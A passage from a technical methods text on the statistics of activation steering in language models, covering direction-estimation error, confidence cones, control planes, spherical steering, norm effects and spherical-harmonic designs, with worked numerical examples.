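| Angle | Neutral | Warm | Playful |
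|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 59° | 22% | 63% | 15% |
| 180° | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 301° | 22% | 63% | 15% |

The rate of warm responses has two peaks, at 59° and 301°, because playful responses replace warm ones near 0°. The combined rate of warm and playful responses has a single peak at 0°. An analyst who saw only the warm rate might conclude that the plane contains two separate directions for warmth.

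Plotting all the categories together shows where one displaces another. Multinomial logistic regression, which models each category's log-odds relative to a reference category, can then show whether a category has two peaks in its log-odds or only in its rate. The result depends on the reference category. For example, the log-odds of warm relative to playful are 3 − 3 cos θ, which peak at 180° even though both kinds of response are rare there.

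The test for extra peaks applies to each category's rate separately. With four categories, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test from 5% to 1.25%. When choosing an operating angle, it is often more useful to know the arc on which a category is the most common outcome than the angle at which its rate peaks. Resampling whole prompts gives confidence intervals for the ends of these arcs, provided each resample keeps all of a prompt's categories together.

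## Uncertainty in the steering direction and the steering plane

The confidence intervals described so far hold the steering plane fixed, although the experimenter estimated its axes, b1 and b2, from a limited set of texts. Another set would have given different axes, so a preferred angle of 140° might instead have been 130°, or the steering might have been weaker at every angle.

### Directions in thousands of dimensions

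Activations in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Vu and Nguyen steered, have 3,584 numbers. In a space that large, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. To see why, take a fixed unit vector as the first coordinate axis and draw a second unit vector at random. The cosine between them is the second vector's first coordinate. Its 3,584 squared coordinates add up to 1 and none of them is special, so each averages 1/3,584. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

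1/√3584 = 0.017

In degrees, the angle is 90° give or take 1°. A cosine of 0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes chance alignment more common. For independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√d, where d = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is the effective number of dimensions and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If d is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.1 could easily arise by chance.

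The von Mises–Fisher distribution is the standard model for unit vectors that cluster around one direction. In p dimensions its density is

f(x) = C exp(κ μᵀx),  C = κ^(p/2 − 1) / ((2π)^(p/2) I_{p/2 − 1}(κ))

where μ is the mean direction, κ the concentration and I a modified Bessel function. The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is the sum of the observed vectors divided by its length. Kulkarni warns that the constant C and the estimate of κ can cause numerical trouble in high dimensions, so analysts usually approximate κ from the mean resultant length R̄:

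κ ≈ R̄(p − R̄²)/(1 − R̄²)

For p = 3,584 and R̄ = 0.5, this gives a κ of about 2,390. On a circle, that κ would give a standard deviation of about 1°, but in 3,584 dimensions nearly all the vectors lie between 58° and 62° from μ. The density is highest at μ, but there is so much more room at larger angles that hardly any vectors fall near it. R̄ is therefore easier to interpret than κ. The distribution assumes that vectors scatter equally in every direction around μ, which activations don't do, so it works better as a benchmark than as a model of steering data.

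### The error of a difference in means

Suppose the two classes of text have n1 and n2 examples. Let δ be the true difference between their mean activations, D its length, and T the total variance within a class, summed over all coordinates. We assume for simplicity that T is the same in both classes. The estimated difference is δ + e, where e is the combined sampling error of the two means. The squared length of e averages T(1/n1 + 1/n2).

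In many dimensions, e is almost perpendicular to δ, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle. The angle ε between the true and estimated directions then satisfies

tan² ε ≈ T(1/n1 + 1/n2)/D²

Vu and Nguyen used 416 and 512 examples for their refusal direction. If T were 25 times D², a typical activation would lie five times as far from its class mean as the two class means lie from each other. In that case, tan² ε = 25 × 0.00436 = 0.109, and the error is about 18°. Other sample sizes and variance ratios give the following errors:

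| Texts per class | T/D² = 5 | T/D² = 25 | T/D² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24° | 45° | 63° |
| 256 | 11° | 24° | 41° |
| 1,000 | 6° | 13° | 24° |

If the texts come in N matched pairs, V/N replaces T(1/n1 + 1/n2), where V is the total variance of the within-pair differences. Matching usually reduces the error, because two texts on the same topic share much of their variation.

An analyst can estimate T from the data, but the length of the measured difference tends to overestimate D. Sampling error raises its squared length to D² + T(1/n1 + 1/n2) on average, so dividing T(1/n1 + 1/n2) by the measured squared length instead of D² gives sin² ε rather than tan² ε.

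Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio that divides the squared length of the mean difference by the sum of the two classes' variances, which is D²/(2T) here. This is half the reciprocal of the variance ratio, so a variance ratio of 25 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.02. With n texts per class, the formula becomes tan² ε = 1/(n × signal-to-noise ratio).

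Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran 6,000 simulations with a known true direction. Each simulation used 400 contrastive pairs, built from the target feature plus a random selection of other features. The rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions was 0.91. A correlation this strong is expected from the formula, because a higher ratio always means a smaller expected error at a fixed sample size.

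An 18° error in b1 usually moves the peak of the response curve by less than 18°, because most of the error points out of the steering plane. Let v be the true direction and w the unit vector along the error. Then v·b2 = −tan ε (w·b2). If w is unrelated to b2, the cosine between them is typically 0.017 in magnitude, and the projection of v onto the plane is only about 0.3° from b1. With 50 effective dimensions, the shift is about 3°. It reaches 18° only if the whole error lies in the plane. The experimenter estimates b2 from the same texts as b1, so w may be related to b2, and the actual shift could be anywhere in this range.

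The part of the error outside the plane weakens the steering. Rotating an activation to b1 puts only cos 18°, or 95%, of its in-plane length along v. The remaining component points in an unrelated direction and may change something else about the text.

### Confidence cones

A confidence cone is the counterpart of a confidence interval for a direction. Ducharme and colleagues introduced bootstrap versions in 1985, and Beran gives a general treatment. For a steering direction, the steps are as follows:

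1. Draw n1 texts with replacement from the first class and n2 from the second. If the texts are paired, draw whole pairs.
2. Recompute the steering direction, including any automatic choice of layer.
3. Record the cosine between the new direction and the original b1.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and find the 5th percentile, c, of the cosines.

The 95% cone contains every unit vector whose cosine with b1 is at least c. Its half-angle is arccos c.

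Beran's proof that such cones reach their stated coverage keeps the number of dimensions fixed while the sample grows. Steering data have thousands of dimensions and often only a few hundred texts, and the bootstrap then makes the cone too narrow. Let E² = T(1/n1 + 1/n2). The measured difference already contains one error of length E, so its length is about √(D² + E²). Resampling adds another error of length E, roughly perpendicular to the measured difference. The angle ε* between a resampled direction and the original one therefore satisfies

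tan² ε* ≈ E²/(D² + E²) = sin² ε

When the true error ε is 18°, the resampled directions lie at an angle ε* of about 17° from the estimate, and the difference hardly matters. With 50 texts per class and a variance ratio of 25, ε is 45° but ε* is only about 35°. If the activations vary in hundreds of directions, this angle varies little between resamples, so a 95% cone would be only slightly wider than 35° and would almost always miss the true direction.

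In the worst case, the two classes have the same mean and the estimated direction is pure noise. The resampled directions still lie about 45° from it, a cosine of about 0.71, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate stability.

Inverting the relation gives a corrected error, ε = arcsin(tan ε*). A more transparent check is to split the texts of each class into two halves at random, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine c between them. The error of the direction from all the texts is then given by

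tan² ε ≈ (1 − c)/(2c)

A cosine c of 0.82 between the halves implies an error of 18° for the full sample. For pure noise, c is close to zero and the estimated error approaches 90°, as it should. Averaging c over many random splits makes the estimate steadier.

### Directional agreement

Researchers often judge a steering direction by its directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and their mean. If x₁, …, xₙ are the difference vectors scaled to length one and S is their sum, the average cosine with the mean direction S/|S| is

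(1/n) Σ xᵢ·S/|S| = S·S/(n|S|) = |S|/n = R̄

Directional agreement among unit vectors is the same as their mean resultant length, R̄, which is positive even for pure noise. If S is the sum of n noise vectors, its squared length is n plus a sum of cross-products that average zero, so |S| is about √n and R̄ = |S|/n is about 1/√n. Noise alone gives an R̄ of about 0.45 with 5 vectors, 0.14 with 50 and 0.06 with 250. The average cosine between different vectors, (nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1), averages zero for noise at every sample size, so it is better for comparing datasets of different sizes.

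Braun used directional agreement to investigate why steering vectors are unreliable. The study tested Llama 2-7B-Chat, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset was about one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 next week. For each dataset, Braun built a steering vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs. Each pair was the same question with two different answers, one that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. Braun then added the vector to the activations on 500 new questions and measured the change in the model's preference for the matching answer.

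The average effect was positive, but the preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

Braun also divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of their mean. This ratio equals 1/R̄ when all the differences are equally long, and their lengths varied fairly little. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones, which implies an R̄ of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. Pure noise would give a ratio of about 22 for the 500 pairs in this part of the study, so even the least steerable datasets had a real direction in common.

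The same numbers give the angular error ε in the estimated direction. If ρ² is the average cosine between different vectors and n is the number of pairs, then tan² ε ≈ (1 − ρ²)/(nρ²). With 250 pairs, the error is about 6° for a ratio of 2 and 14° for a ratio of 4, so the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.99 or 0.97 with the true mean direction. That error is too small to explain why some behaviours steer well and others barely steer. A more likely reason is that the difference vectors vary in direction from prompt to prompt. In the least steerable datasets, a typical difference vector lies more than 75° from the mean. More pairs would make the estimate of the mean more precise but would not bring the individual vectors closer to it.

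Braun's convergence experiment supports the same conclusion. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were a subset of the 500, which inflates the cosine, since even pure noise would give √(150/500) = 0.55. After correction for the overlap, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to an error of about 22°, which would fall to about 17° with 250 pairs.

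Changing the format of the examples moved the direction much further than resampling a few hundred examples in the same format. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven formats, some of which added an instruction or five worked examples before the question. Vectors from the same dataset in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Within a single format, vectors built from 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99, although vectors built from 5 to 30 varied widely. Each dataset has only 1,000 examples, so the larger samples overlapped, and independent ones would agree somewhat less. The formats still steered about equally well on average. A confidence cone covers only the sampling of texts within one format, and it can exclude other directions that work just as well.

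The format also affects directional agreement. With an instruction and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough to give a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector in most datasets, yet steering was no more reliable. Agreement is probably this high because every pair contains the same two contrasting instructions, which add the same component to every difference vector. High agreement in such a dataset may mostly reflect the wording of the instructions, so agreement is comparable only between datasets that use the same format.

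Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. Across models, steerability (how steeply the model's preference rises with steering strength) had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement and 0.69 to 0.82 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Based on simulations, they suggest that these measures predict steerability because they track how well the estimated vector recovers the true direction. Braun's figures make it doubtful that sampling error matters much here, since a few hundred pairs already recover the mean direction well. A systematic difference between the classes, such as happy texts also being longer, could still pull the mean away from the behaviour. The simulations did not test this, because the other features followed the same distribution in both classes.

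### The second axis

The second axis is usually harder to estimate than the first. It is computed from u, the first principal component of the candidate directions, and a model with 28 blocks and two candidates per block has at most 56 candidates. These all come from the same texts, so one unusual text affects every layer, and the layers should not be resampled as if they were independent. Each bootstrap round should redraw the texts, recompute the candidates at every layer and repeat the principal component analysis.

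Two details of that analysis, centring and scaling, can change b2 considerably. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean vector before finding the main directions, whereas a plain singular value decomposition doesn't, as Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. Most candidates point in similar directions, so without centring u would lie close to b1. If their cosine were 0.98, removing the part along b1 would leave only a fifth of u's length, and an error of 3° in u could become one of 15° in b2. Scaling matters because Vu and Nguyen's algorithm runs on candidates of different lengths. A candidate twice as far from the mean contributes four times as much variance, so layers with long candidates can dominate b2.

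The stability of u also depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, which are the variances along the first two principal components. Suppose a new set of texts adds a covariance of c between these components. The first component then turns towards the second by

½ arctan(2c/(λ₁ − λ₂))

With λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 2, a disturbance of c = 0.3 turns u by 6°. If λ₂ is 4, the same disturbance turns u by 15°. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the direction of u is largely arbitrary, even if the candidates are precise. Studies that use this construction should therefore report the first few eigenvalues.

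Principal angles measure how far a whole plane moves. Put the axes of the original plane in the columns of a matrix B and those of a resampled plane in B*. The two singular values of the 2 × 2 matrix BᵀB* are the cosines of the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other, and the second is the angle between the remaining directions. For example, let

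BᵀB* = [0.95, 0.05; −0.10, 0.60]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The singular values are 0.96 and 0.60, so the principal angles are 17° and 53°. The planes nearly share one direction, but the second is mostly new. Two random planes in 3,584 dimensions have both angles close to 90°. Principal angles don't depend on the signs of the axes or on where 0° lies, so they separate the stability of the plane from the labelling of angles within it.

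Instability in b2 matters only if b2 affects the behaviour. If the behaviour depends only on the component along b1, the response curve is a function of cos θ, so it is symmetric about 0° and would be the same with any second axis. Wang and colleagues found that the number of directions that matter can differ even between two forms of one behaviour. They built subspaces of one to five dimensions from 200 contrastive examples in two models. Directions beyond the first added little for refusals triggered by safety training, but even five dimensions did not reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as when the model is instructed to decline everything.

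### Fixing the sign before pooling

Because the sign of b2 is arbitrary, some resamples or models may give mirror-image curves. Averaging curves with random signs cancels their sine terms. For example, the curve 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ + 0.15 sin 2θ would average to 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ, and its peak would move from 30° to 0°. The mean preferred angle can also be wrong. If every model peaks at 140° but half have a reversed b2, the sample contains equal numbers of 140° and 220°, and its mean direction is 180°.

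Within one model, reversing a resampled b2 whenever its cosine with the original b2 is negative keeps the sign consistent. If many of these cosines are close to zero, the choice of sign is nearly random and the second axis is too unstable to use. Different models have no common activation space, so matching signs across them requires a rule based on meaning. One such rule chooses the sign that gives late layers a larger b2 coordinate than early ones, since the candidates drift smoothly across the plane with depth. Another chooses the sign that gives the steering direction for a second named concept, such as excitement, a positive b2 coordinate.

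The rule for choosing the sign of b2 must not use the behaviour scores. If an analyst reverses b2 wherever needed to put each model's peak between 0° and 180°, preferred angles that were uniform around the circle would then have an R̄ of about 0.64. With ten models, the Rayleigh test would give p ≈ 0.02, even though the agreement came only from the analyst's choice of signs.

Some summaries do not depend on the sign of u. The matrix uuᵀ is the same for u and −u, so an analyst can average it over resamples and take the average's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as the typical axis. Kulkarni describes this method for nerve fibres in brain scans. Beran constructs a confidence set for the axis, a double cone that opens in both directions, by bootstrapping the squared cosine. This set requires the largest eigenvalue to be unique and, like the single cone, has a guarantee only for a fixed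 number of dimensions.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the preferred angle

Measuring how much the plane contributes to the uncertainty of a preferred angle requires sweeps in several resampled planes. For each model, Vu and Nguyen needed about 15 minutes on one GPU to build the plane and about 10 minutes to generate the evaluation responses. If the experimenter saves the activations of every text, rebuilding the plane takes almost no time, so 20 extra sweeps at 10 minutes each would take a little over three hours.

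The final interval should combine the uncertainty from the plane and from the evaluation prompts. Each bootstrap round picks one of the resampled planes at random, resamples the evaluation prompts, and computes the preferred angle from that plane's sweep. As before, the percentiles of the wrapped differences from the original estimate give the interval. With only 20 planes, the interval's limits are rough, but they would be enough to tell whether the plane or the prompts contribute more uncertainty.

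Resampled planes are unsuitable for estimating the strength of steering because each one adds a new sampling error to the original one. An 18° error in b1 becomes about 25°, so sweeps in the resampled planes will tend to show a smaller amplitude than sweeps in the original plane.

### Random planes as a null distribution

A sweep can show a response even in a plane that has nothing to do with the behaviour, because large rotations disturb the text. Random planes, which Vu and Nguyen also tried as a control, show how large a response to expect from this disturbance alone. The experimenter draws M random planes, runs the same sweep in each and computes the same statistic, such as the first-harmonic amplitude. The p-value has the same form as in the random-shift test, with random planes in place of shifted datasets, so it can't be below 1/(1 + M). For a single random plane, that limit is 0.5.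 Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 planes and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. With these minimum numbers, the real plane's statistic has to be larger than every random plane's. Eight angles per plane are usually enough to estimate the amplitude of a broad curve, so 19 planes need 152 angle settings, about as many as four full sweeps. The real plane's amplitude should come from the same eight angles.

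Planes drawn uniformly from the whole space are too weak a control. On average, such a plane contains only 2/3,584 of an activation's squared length, or 2.4% of its length. Rotating that part by 180° changes the activation by less than 5% of its length, while the same rotation in a steering plane that holds 20% of the length changes it by 40%. A flat curve in a random plane may therefore only mean that the rotation barely changed the activation.

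Shuffling the labels gives a fairer comparison. The experimenter randomly reassigns the texts to the two classes, keeping the class sizes, and repeats the whole construction of the plane. The resulting planes tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, so rotating within them has a larger effect. They may still contain a smaller share of the activation's length than the real plane, so the experimenter should report the average share for each. If the experimenter tried several layers or constructions and kept the one that steered best, they should make the same number of attempts with every shuffled dataset.

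Replacing both axes tests the plane as a whole. To test the second axis alone, the experimenter keeps b1 and replaces only b2 with random directions. The sine terms of the response curve are then the natural statistic, because they vanish if only b1 matters. Their combined size, √(Σ bₕ²), doesn't depend on the sign of b2. If the real b2 doesn't produce larger sine terms than the random directions do, there is little reason to think a preferred angle away from 0° or 180° is meaningful.

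## Rotation toward a target and sweeps over a sphere

Angular steering needs a second axis, b2, which is hard to estimate and has no named meaning. Spherical steering avoids this by rotating each activation directly toward a target direction. The angle from the target runs from 0° to 180° and does not wrap, so sweeping it requires different statistics from sweeping a full circle.

### The shortest arc

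Let r be the norm (length) of the activation h, s the target direction, and c the cosine of the angle between h and s. The residual direction v is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s:

v = (h/r − cs) / √(1 − c²)

To give the activation a target cosine γ with s, spherical steering replaces it with

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

The vector in brackets has length one, so the norm stays at r. The new angle from the target is θ = arccos γ. For the earlier activation (3, 4, 12) and s = (1, 0, 0), r is 13, c is 0.23 and v is (0, 0.32, 0.95). The activation starts 77° from the target. Setting γ = 0.5 moves it to (6.5, 3.6, 10.7), which is 60° from the target.

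This rotation is in the plane containing h and s, so each activation has its own plane. Vu and Nguyen use one fixed plane, which limits how close an activation can get to the target, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. The part of the activation outside the plane doesn't move, so the cosine with b1 can't exceed |Ph|/|h|. For (3, 4, 12) this limit is 5/13, so rotating to 0° in an angular sweep leaves that activation 67° from b1, whereas a spherical sweep puts it exactly on the target at 0°.

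*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) sets the fraction t of the arc to the target that each activation travels, rather than the activation's final cosine with the target. At t = 0.5, an activation 80° from the target moves to 40°, and one at 120° moves to 60°. The shortest arc is undefined only when an activation points exactly away from the target, because all routes are then equally short.

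You and colleagues add a gate that chooses t separately for each token:

t = α(−tanh(κc) − β)/(1 − β), limited to the range from 0 to 1

A gate rotates tokens that point away from the target the most and leaves those already close to it unchanged. The sweep varies α, which scales the rotation but doesn't by itself determine how far each token turns. *Steering Geometry* (2026) uses the same kind of gate to steer models towards human values.

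A gate can distort comparisons between directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matched the strength of several directions on neutral text, but on the task the gate let some of them make larger changes than others. The paper warns against interpreting that comparison on its own, and it did not include an ungated run. Recording each token's angle before and after steering would show how much the rotations differed.

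### Bounded angles and cosine aliasing

Two angles on a full circle can share a cosine, since cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so plotting a full-circle sweep against the cosine merges different conditions. The lopsided curve from earlier sections, 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ + 0.15 sin 2θ, gives success rates of 89% at 30° and 63% at 330°. Both angles have a cosine of 0.87, and averaging their rates gives 76%. Averaging such pairs around the whole circle moves the peak from 30° to 0°, as pooling mirror-image curves does. This cosine aliasing can't happen between 0° and 180°, the range that Nguyen and colleagues sweep, because each cosine there belongs to a single angle.

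Equal steps in angle are still unequal steps in cosine:

| Angle from target | 90° | 75° | 60° | 45° | 30° | 15° | 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 |

As a vector rotates from 90° away from the target into alignment with it, the first 15° adds 0.26 to the cosine and the last 15° adds only 0.03. Switching between angle and cosine doesn't change which condition is best, but it turns a straight line into a curve. Averages also depend on the scale. Two tokens at 30° and 90° have a mean angle of 60°, while their mean cosine, 0.43, corresponds to 64°.

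A spherical sweep is an ordinary dose–response experiment, so analysts can use splines, logistic regression or monotone regression. Circular methods are unsuitable because 0° and 180° are opposite extremes. A curve that repeats every 180° would give them the same score, and a fitted cosine could peak at −20°, which is outside the possible range of 0° to 180°. If the score keeps rising as the angle falls to 0°, the best dose is at the end of the range, and the delta formula for a peak does not apply because the slope there need not be zero.

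You and colleagues report a typical sweep on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common falsehoods. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at one layer:

| α | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
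| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.7 | 41.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Accuracy rises throughout, while the product of the truthful and informative rates peaks between α = 0.5 and 0.6. The peak arises because one rate rises as the other falls, so it doesn't show that a particular angle is best for truthfulness. The product equals the share of answers that are both truthful and informative only if the two properties are independent. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 51% to 59% at α = 0.5 and from 47% to 72% at α = 0.6. Because these ranges overlap, the data don't establish which setting is better, but scoring each answer on both properties would.

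### When the norm needs to be a second variable

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether angle alone explains the effects of steering. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets, of which one covered truthfulness, two sentiment and one toxicity. They steered each model at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the network. They measured the steered behaviour, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 general-knowledge questions. The experiments used one random seed and two folds (ways of splitting the data).

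In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the norm changed the probes' accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%. But a linear probe on a single number can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a concept that appears at both unusually small and unusually large norms.

To see whether the norm affects steering, they compared rotation with addition at the same angle. Adding a multiple of s leaves the perpendicular part of the activation unchanged, with length r√(1 − c²). At the target cosine γ, that part must be √(1 − γ²) times the new norm. Addition therefore multiplies the norm by

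√((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²))

For an activation that starts perpendicular to the target, the increase is 5% at γ = 0.3, 15% at γ = 0.5 and 40% at γ = 0.7. At high γ, addition gave much lower perplexity than rotation and usually better general-knowledge accuracy. The behaviour scores were similar on average.

Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated activations to a fixed γ and multiplied their norm by β. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the last column gives the change in the behaviour score, in percentage points, with the norm preserved:

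| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Behaviour change at β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 |

The 1.8-fold improvement is the drop in perplexity at γ = 0.7, from 151.8 to 83.5 times the baseline. That is still very poor, and the behaviour score is worse than at γ = 0.3, so a larger norm helps most at strengths that are bad choices anyway. The best β at high γ was the largest one tested, so the optimum may be higher.

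At γ = 0.7, perplexity was lowest with β = 1.2 in all 70 folds counted, although seven models, four datasets and two folds make only 56. The folds share models, datasets and a seed, so they are far from independent. The same result in all seven models is still decent evidence that the direction of the effect is real, because if the norm made no difference, the probability that all seven would have lower perplexity at β = 1.2 than at β = 1.0 would be 1 in 128.

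Adding the same vector to every token and then restoring the original norms gave almost the same perplexity as leaving the norms enlarged. But at the same mean cosine, rotating every token by a fixed number of degrees gave much worse perplexity than addition with restored norms. The first token of a prompt may explain this difference. Its norm is exceptionally large in Llama and Qwen models, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as far as the other tokens. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unsteered would test this explanation.

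Norms also vary between prompts. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found that the last token's norm had a standard deviation of 2.5% to 7.3% of its mean in four models. Aparin and Gaintseva found 6% to 9% in their Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma. Adding the same vector turns a short activation further than a long one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the added vector to between 0 and 1 times each activation's norm. If the activation starts perpendicular to the target, the largest addition turns it by 45° and increases its norm by 41%.

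The analysis needs the norm as a second variable when conditions change the norm by different amounts, as in any comparison of addition with rotation. A suitable model for log perplexity includes the angle, the log of the norm ratio and their product. The product matters because the norm's effect depends on the angle. In the table, a 1% larger norm goes with about 4% lower perplexity at γ = 0.7, 1.6% at γ = 0.5 and 0.1% at γ = 0.3. A sweep that preserves every norm can use the angle alone, but its results apply only to the norms it preserves.

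### Choosing directions on a sphere

Activations with the same norm and the same angle from the target s can still differ. They form a circle of latitude around s, or a higher-dimensional version of one. Aparin and Gaintseva moved activations along this latitude, away from the shortest-arc solution. Perplexity rose by 5–6% after a move of 0.1 radians (6°) and by 22–23% after 0.2 radians.

Nguyen and colleagues search along the latitude for the point that least disturbs the model's other features. In all four models they tested, average accuracy on six small benchmarks was within 0.4 percentage points of the shortest-arc result. The shortest arc therefore seems a good default, but mapping how a behaviour varies in both directions requires a sweep over two angles.

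An experimenter might build three perpendicular axes, b1, b2 and b3, from contrasts for warmth, playfulness and energy. A direction in the space they span is a unit vector x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), or a point on an ordinary sphere. The experimenter rotates the part of every activation that lies in this space to point along x, then measures how often the model's answers are cheerful. Latitude is bounded and longitude wraps around, so neither purely circular nor ordinary one-variable methods are enough.

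A grid with 10° steps in latitude and longitude has 614 points, crowded around the poles. About 24% of them lie within 25° of a pole, in regions that cover only 9% of the sphere. An unweighted average would overweight these regions, and the result would depend on the experimenter's choice of polar axis.

Spherical t-designs avoid the crowding. They are point sets on which every polynomial of degree t or lower has the same average as on the whole sphere. The six corners of an octahedron form a 3-design, and the twelve corners of an icosahedron form a 5-design. Haines (2024), in *Optimal Designs for Spherical Harmonic Regression*, explains that a t-design with t ≥ 2L is optimal for fitting a response surface of degree L, assuming independent errors with equal variance. Latitude–longitude designs with carefully chosen latitudes can be equally precise for the same number of responses, but they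 need more directions:

| Degree L | Coefficients | Directions, smallest t-design | Directions, latitude–longitude design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 42 |
| 4 | 25 | 36 | 81 |
| 7 | 64 | 108 | 345 |

### Spherical-harmonic regression

Spherical harmonics are the sphere's counterpart of the cosine and sine terms in one-angle harmonic regression. Degree 0 is a constant. Degree 1 has three terms, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and degree 2 has five: x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃, x₁² − x₂² and 3x₃² − 1. Each degree ℓ adds 2ℓ + 1 terms, so a fit up to degree L has (L + 1)² coefficients.

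The degree-one fit is

m(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ = β₀ + A cos ω

where A is the length of the vector β = (β₁, β₂, β₃) and ω is the angle between x and β. The preferred direction is β/A. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* describes neurons that follow the same pattern for arm movements: rotating a neuron's two-dimensional tuning curve around its preferred direction gives its tuning in three dimensions.

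With n directions in a t-design (t ≥ 2), least squares gives β = (3/n) Σ Yᵢxᵢ, where Yᵢ is the average score at direction xᵢ. If these averages have independent errors with standard error σ, each coefficient has the standard error se = σ√(3/n). The error can push the estimated direction sideways in two dimensions, so the 95% confidence cone has a half-angle of

arcsin(2.45 se/A)

As on the circle, a joint test of the coefficients should first reject zero amplitude, which here requires A > 2.80 se. If the experimenter reuses prompts, a bootstrap over whole prompts gives the half-angle instead.

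Suppose an octahedron sweep has 100 independent responses per direction. The rates of cheerful responses are 70% at b1 and 30% at −b1, 60% at b2 and 40% at −b2, and 70% at b3 and 30% at −b3. Half the difference within each pair gives β = (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), so A is 0.3. The preferred direction is (⅔, ⅓, ⅔), with a predicted rate of 80%. With σ = 0.05, se is 0.035 and the cone's half-angle is 17°.

This result could be badly wrong, because x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are all zero at the corners of an octahedron. Suppose warmth and energy each make answers more cheerful but work poorly together:

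m(x) = 0.5 + 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 0.4x₁x₃

The six measured rates would be identical, but the true rate at the estimated best direction would be only 62%. The surface has two peaks of 76%, at (0.89, 0.25, −0.39) and (−0.39, 0.25, 0.89), each 65° from that direction. An icosahedron sweep can estimate all nine coefficients up to degree 2. With 100 responses per direction, the coefficient of x₁x₃ has a standard error of 0.056, so the sweep would easily detect this interaction.

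### Finding further peaks

To find peaks, the analyst evaluates the fitted surface at a few thousand evenly spread points, climbs from each, and counts climbs that end at the same place as one peak. A degree-two surface can have at most two peaks, so looking for a third requires at least degree three and 24 directions. As on a circle, higher degrees can produce ripples around a steep edge.

Confirming a second peak is harder on a sphere than on a circle because a route between the peaks can go around a dip. On a circle, any route has to cross one of two dips. The lower peak should be compared with the highest pass, which is the lowest point on the route between the peaks that dips least. In the example, the rate is 62% at the supposed best direction, 14 percentage points below the peaks. The best route never falls below 68%, so the peaks stand out by only 8 points. Refitting the surface to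 resampled prompts gives an interval for this difference, but testing a few low points on new prompts can't rule out a higher route elsewhere.

### Why a full high-dimensional sweep is infeasible

Dette, Konstantinou and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal designs for regression with spherical data*, extend the regression to spheres in any number of dimensions. Their formula gives the number of coefficients up to degree L in p dimensions as

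Σ (p + 2ℓ − 2)(ℓ + p − 3)! / (ℓ! (p − 2)!),  ℓ = 0, …, L

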